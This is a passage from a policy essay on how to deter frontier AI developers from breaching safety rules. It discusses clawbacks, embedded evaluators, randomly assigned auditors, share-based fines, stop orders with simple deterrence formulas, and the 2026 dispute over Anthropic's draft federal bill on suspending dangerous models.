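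An executive who would lose a bonus for skipping a required safety test might likewise order a superficial one. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses when the companies correct their accounts, even if nobody was at fault. That rule now applies to Anthropic, but breaching a safety framework would not trigger it. A similar rule for safety would need its own trigger and someone outside the company to decide whether it had been met.

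### Monitors and auditors

Independent monitors reduced companies' violations, but only while the monitors were on site. The nearest equivalent in AI is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators and that federal law should require them.

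Unlike a monitor, an embedded evaluator would not have to leave after two or three years. But Anthropic hosts its evaluators voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. The finding about monitors concerns outsiders whom prosecutors imposed under threat of a criminal case.

Who hires the outsider also matters. Factories in Gujarat had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors by lot to a random half of 473 factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

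Under the usual system, auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Illinois will let developers choose their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be rehired will have a reason to be lenient.

### Taking the profit, or taking shares

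Making a company surrender its gain cannot by itself deter a violation unless detection is certain, and there is little direct evidence of how it affects conduct. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission tried a version suited to software, requiring Everalbum, a photo app accused of misleading its users, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with their pictures. For a frontier developer, losing a model could cost far more than any current fine. However, a developer that skipped a safety test can usually run it later, so deleting the model would often destroy something useful without improving safety.

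Law professor John Coffee proposed in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that companies pay fines in newly issued shares instead of cash, with the shares going to a fund for crime victims. He was concerned that when detection is unlikely, the fine needed for deterrence can exceed the cash a company has, and collecting it would hurt workers and customers. New shares take value from the existing owners without taking money out of the business.

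If a company has N shares and must hand over a fraction d of itself, it issues

n = Nd/(1 − d)

new ones. To hand over 1 percent, a company with a billion shares would issue about 10.1 million. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $15 billion, more than nine times the largest EU fine estimated for the company. Against the central estimate of $1.35 billion for a three-month head start, it would deter if the chance of punishment was above 9 percent. The EU's maximum requires 84 percent.

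Share fines suit companies whose value depends mostly on expected future profits. OpenAI, which is losing money, would have to raise cash to pay a large fine but could issue shares immediately. An executive who owns 2 percent of Anthropic would lose $300 million on paper from a 1 percent share fine, which is harder to ignore than a fine the company pays in cash.

Fines paid in shares also have drawbacks. A public fund that kept its shares would profit when the developer released models faster, so it would need to sell them promptly. A share fine also cannot take more than the whole company, so it could not match the damage from a catastrophe that exceeded the developer's value. Regulators have not adopted share fines as a regular punishment, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone.

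### What made fines work elsewhere

The successful cases had features that AI regulation mostly lacks so far.

| Condition | Paper mills | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks | Regular discharge reports, as well as inspections | Quarterly risk summaries in California; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Measurable violations | Discharges above a numerical limit | Clear for a missing document, disputable for most safety promises |
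| Repeated fines | Common enough for other mills to notice | None under an AI safety law by early December 2026 |
| Cost of complying | Often a matter of better maintenance | Sometimes a delay worth hundreds of millions of dollars |

The last row limits how far the finding about mills applies to AI developers. A fine changed the mills' behaviour by raising p, which was enough because obeying the law was fairly cheap. Raising p does little to stop an early release when the maximum fine is $1 million, so the finding applies mainly to duties that cost little, such as publishing reports on time.

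Deterrence is easier in AI in one respect, because only a few developers would have to notice the first serious penalty. Publicity might also work well, since the employers in Johnson's study feared their own workers' reactions, and AI researchers can easily move to a rival.

Regulators can also create some of the missing conditions. Major releases are rare and each one is new, but developers train, test and use models internally all the time, and an inspector could check that work every month. Regulators can also write rules that make compliance easier to measure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An inspector could compare two dates almost as easily as a pollution reading with its limit, although the parties might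 still argue about whether a model was "much more capable".

### Stop orders

A stop order removes the opportunity to gain, so its effect does not depend, as a fine's does, on how a company weighs that gain against the penalty. The evidence on stop orders comes from individual cases, not from studies like those of mills and workplaces.

An order can work quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers the next day, according to the Miami Herald. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* explains that the government used its power over exports. No fine has changed what an AI developer offers so fast, but Americans also lost access to the models, though the order did not mention them.

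An order can also produce lasting changes if the regulator will lift it only once the company has made them. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

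Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 because its staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management and controls. The Fed lifted this cap in June 2025. Unlike a fine, the cap kept costing the bank money until it reformed. But the bank also changed its leaders and faced several other orders during those seven years, so nobody can say how much of its reform was due to the cap.

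Combining an order with a fine can make deterrence much easier. Let g₀ be the part of the gain, g, that the developer collects before the order takes effect. If one investigation leads to both the order and a fine of F, with probability p, the developer expects

(1 − p)g + p(g₀ − F).

Breaking the rule is unprofitable if

p > g/(g − g₀ + F).

Under the central assumptions for a developer of Anthropic's size, a three-month head start is worth $1.35 billion and a one-week head start $70 million. With the EU's maximum fine of $1.6 billion and an order after one week, the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer falls from 84 percent to 47 percent. If the order comes only after the three months are over, the developer has already gained the full $1.35 billion, and the chance needed stays at 84 percent.

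With California's $1 million maximum fine, a developer certain to be ordered to withdraw its model after one week would still make a net gain of about $69 million from releasing early, unless it lost customers by withdrawing the model. The order would still protect the public from most of the early release. So an order limits the harm from a violation even if it doesn't deter it, but only if the government can issue the order quickly. Whether the government can do so is the main point in dispute over a bill drafted by Anthropic.

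### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

While California was debating SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic argued for "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a letter quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. By June 2026, the company was asking Congress to create a legal power to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

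*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order first and defend it afterwards.

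Critics said this would make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The experiment in Gujarat somewhat supports that prediction.

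The threshold drew separate complaints. According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), no AI incident publicly disclosed as of mid-October would have met it. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, injured nobody.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the threshold came straight from California law and that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces. The draft left export controls and other national-security powers in place. Cimino accepted that the threshold could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and said it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

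In August 2026, a federal court ruled that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models (Faegre Drinker, 2026). An official who could suspend a model without a judge's approval could similarly use that threat to win other concessions. Requiring a court's approval makes such abuse harder.

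Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the comparison with workplaces fails because a frontier model might cause irreversible harm. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing its case. Even the workplace law that Cimino cited lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

The appeal to California law is also weaker than it looks. SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report. If that definition is too narrow, the developer's plans and reports leave out some risks. Under Anthropic's draft, the government can stop a model only if the risk meets the same thresholds and is imminent.

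How likely a harm must be before the government acts should depend on its size. Under the central assumptions, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost a developer about $560 million. Suppose a justified one would prevent a harm of h. Ignoring everyone else's losses, suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds

$560 million/(h + $560 million).

By this calculation, suspending a model is justified if the chance of a $1 billion harm is above 36 percent, or if the chance of a $100 billion harm is above about 0.6 percent. A judge might reasonably decide that a danger with a 1 percent chance of being real is not "imminent", and so leave a model in use even when the potential harm is $100 billion. The draft would also exclude a model that was 90 percent likely to cause $900 million of damage, because that amount is below the threshold, though the expected harm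 of $810 million exceeds the cost of the delay.

The calculation leaves out users who depend on the model, and counting them would raise the required probability. It also leaves out the harm from political abuse, which is harder to quantify. A short emergency order that expires unless a court renews it would address both sides' main concerns, because the government could act before the harm occurred and an official with a bad motive would have to face a judge within days or weeks.

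Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. It told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland agrees that the government needs this power, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says he wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and rejects the idea that liability alone can keep AI safe.
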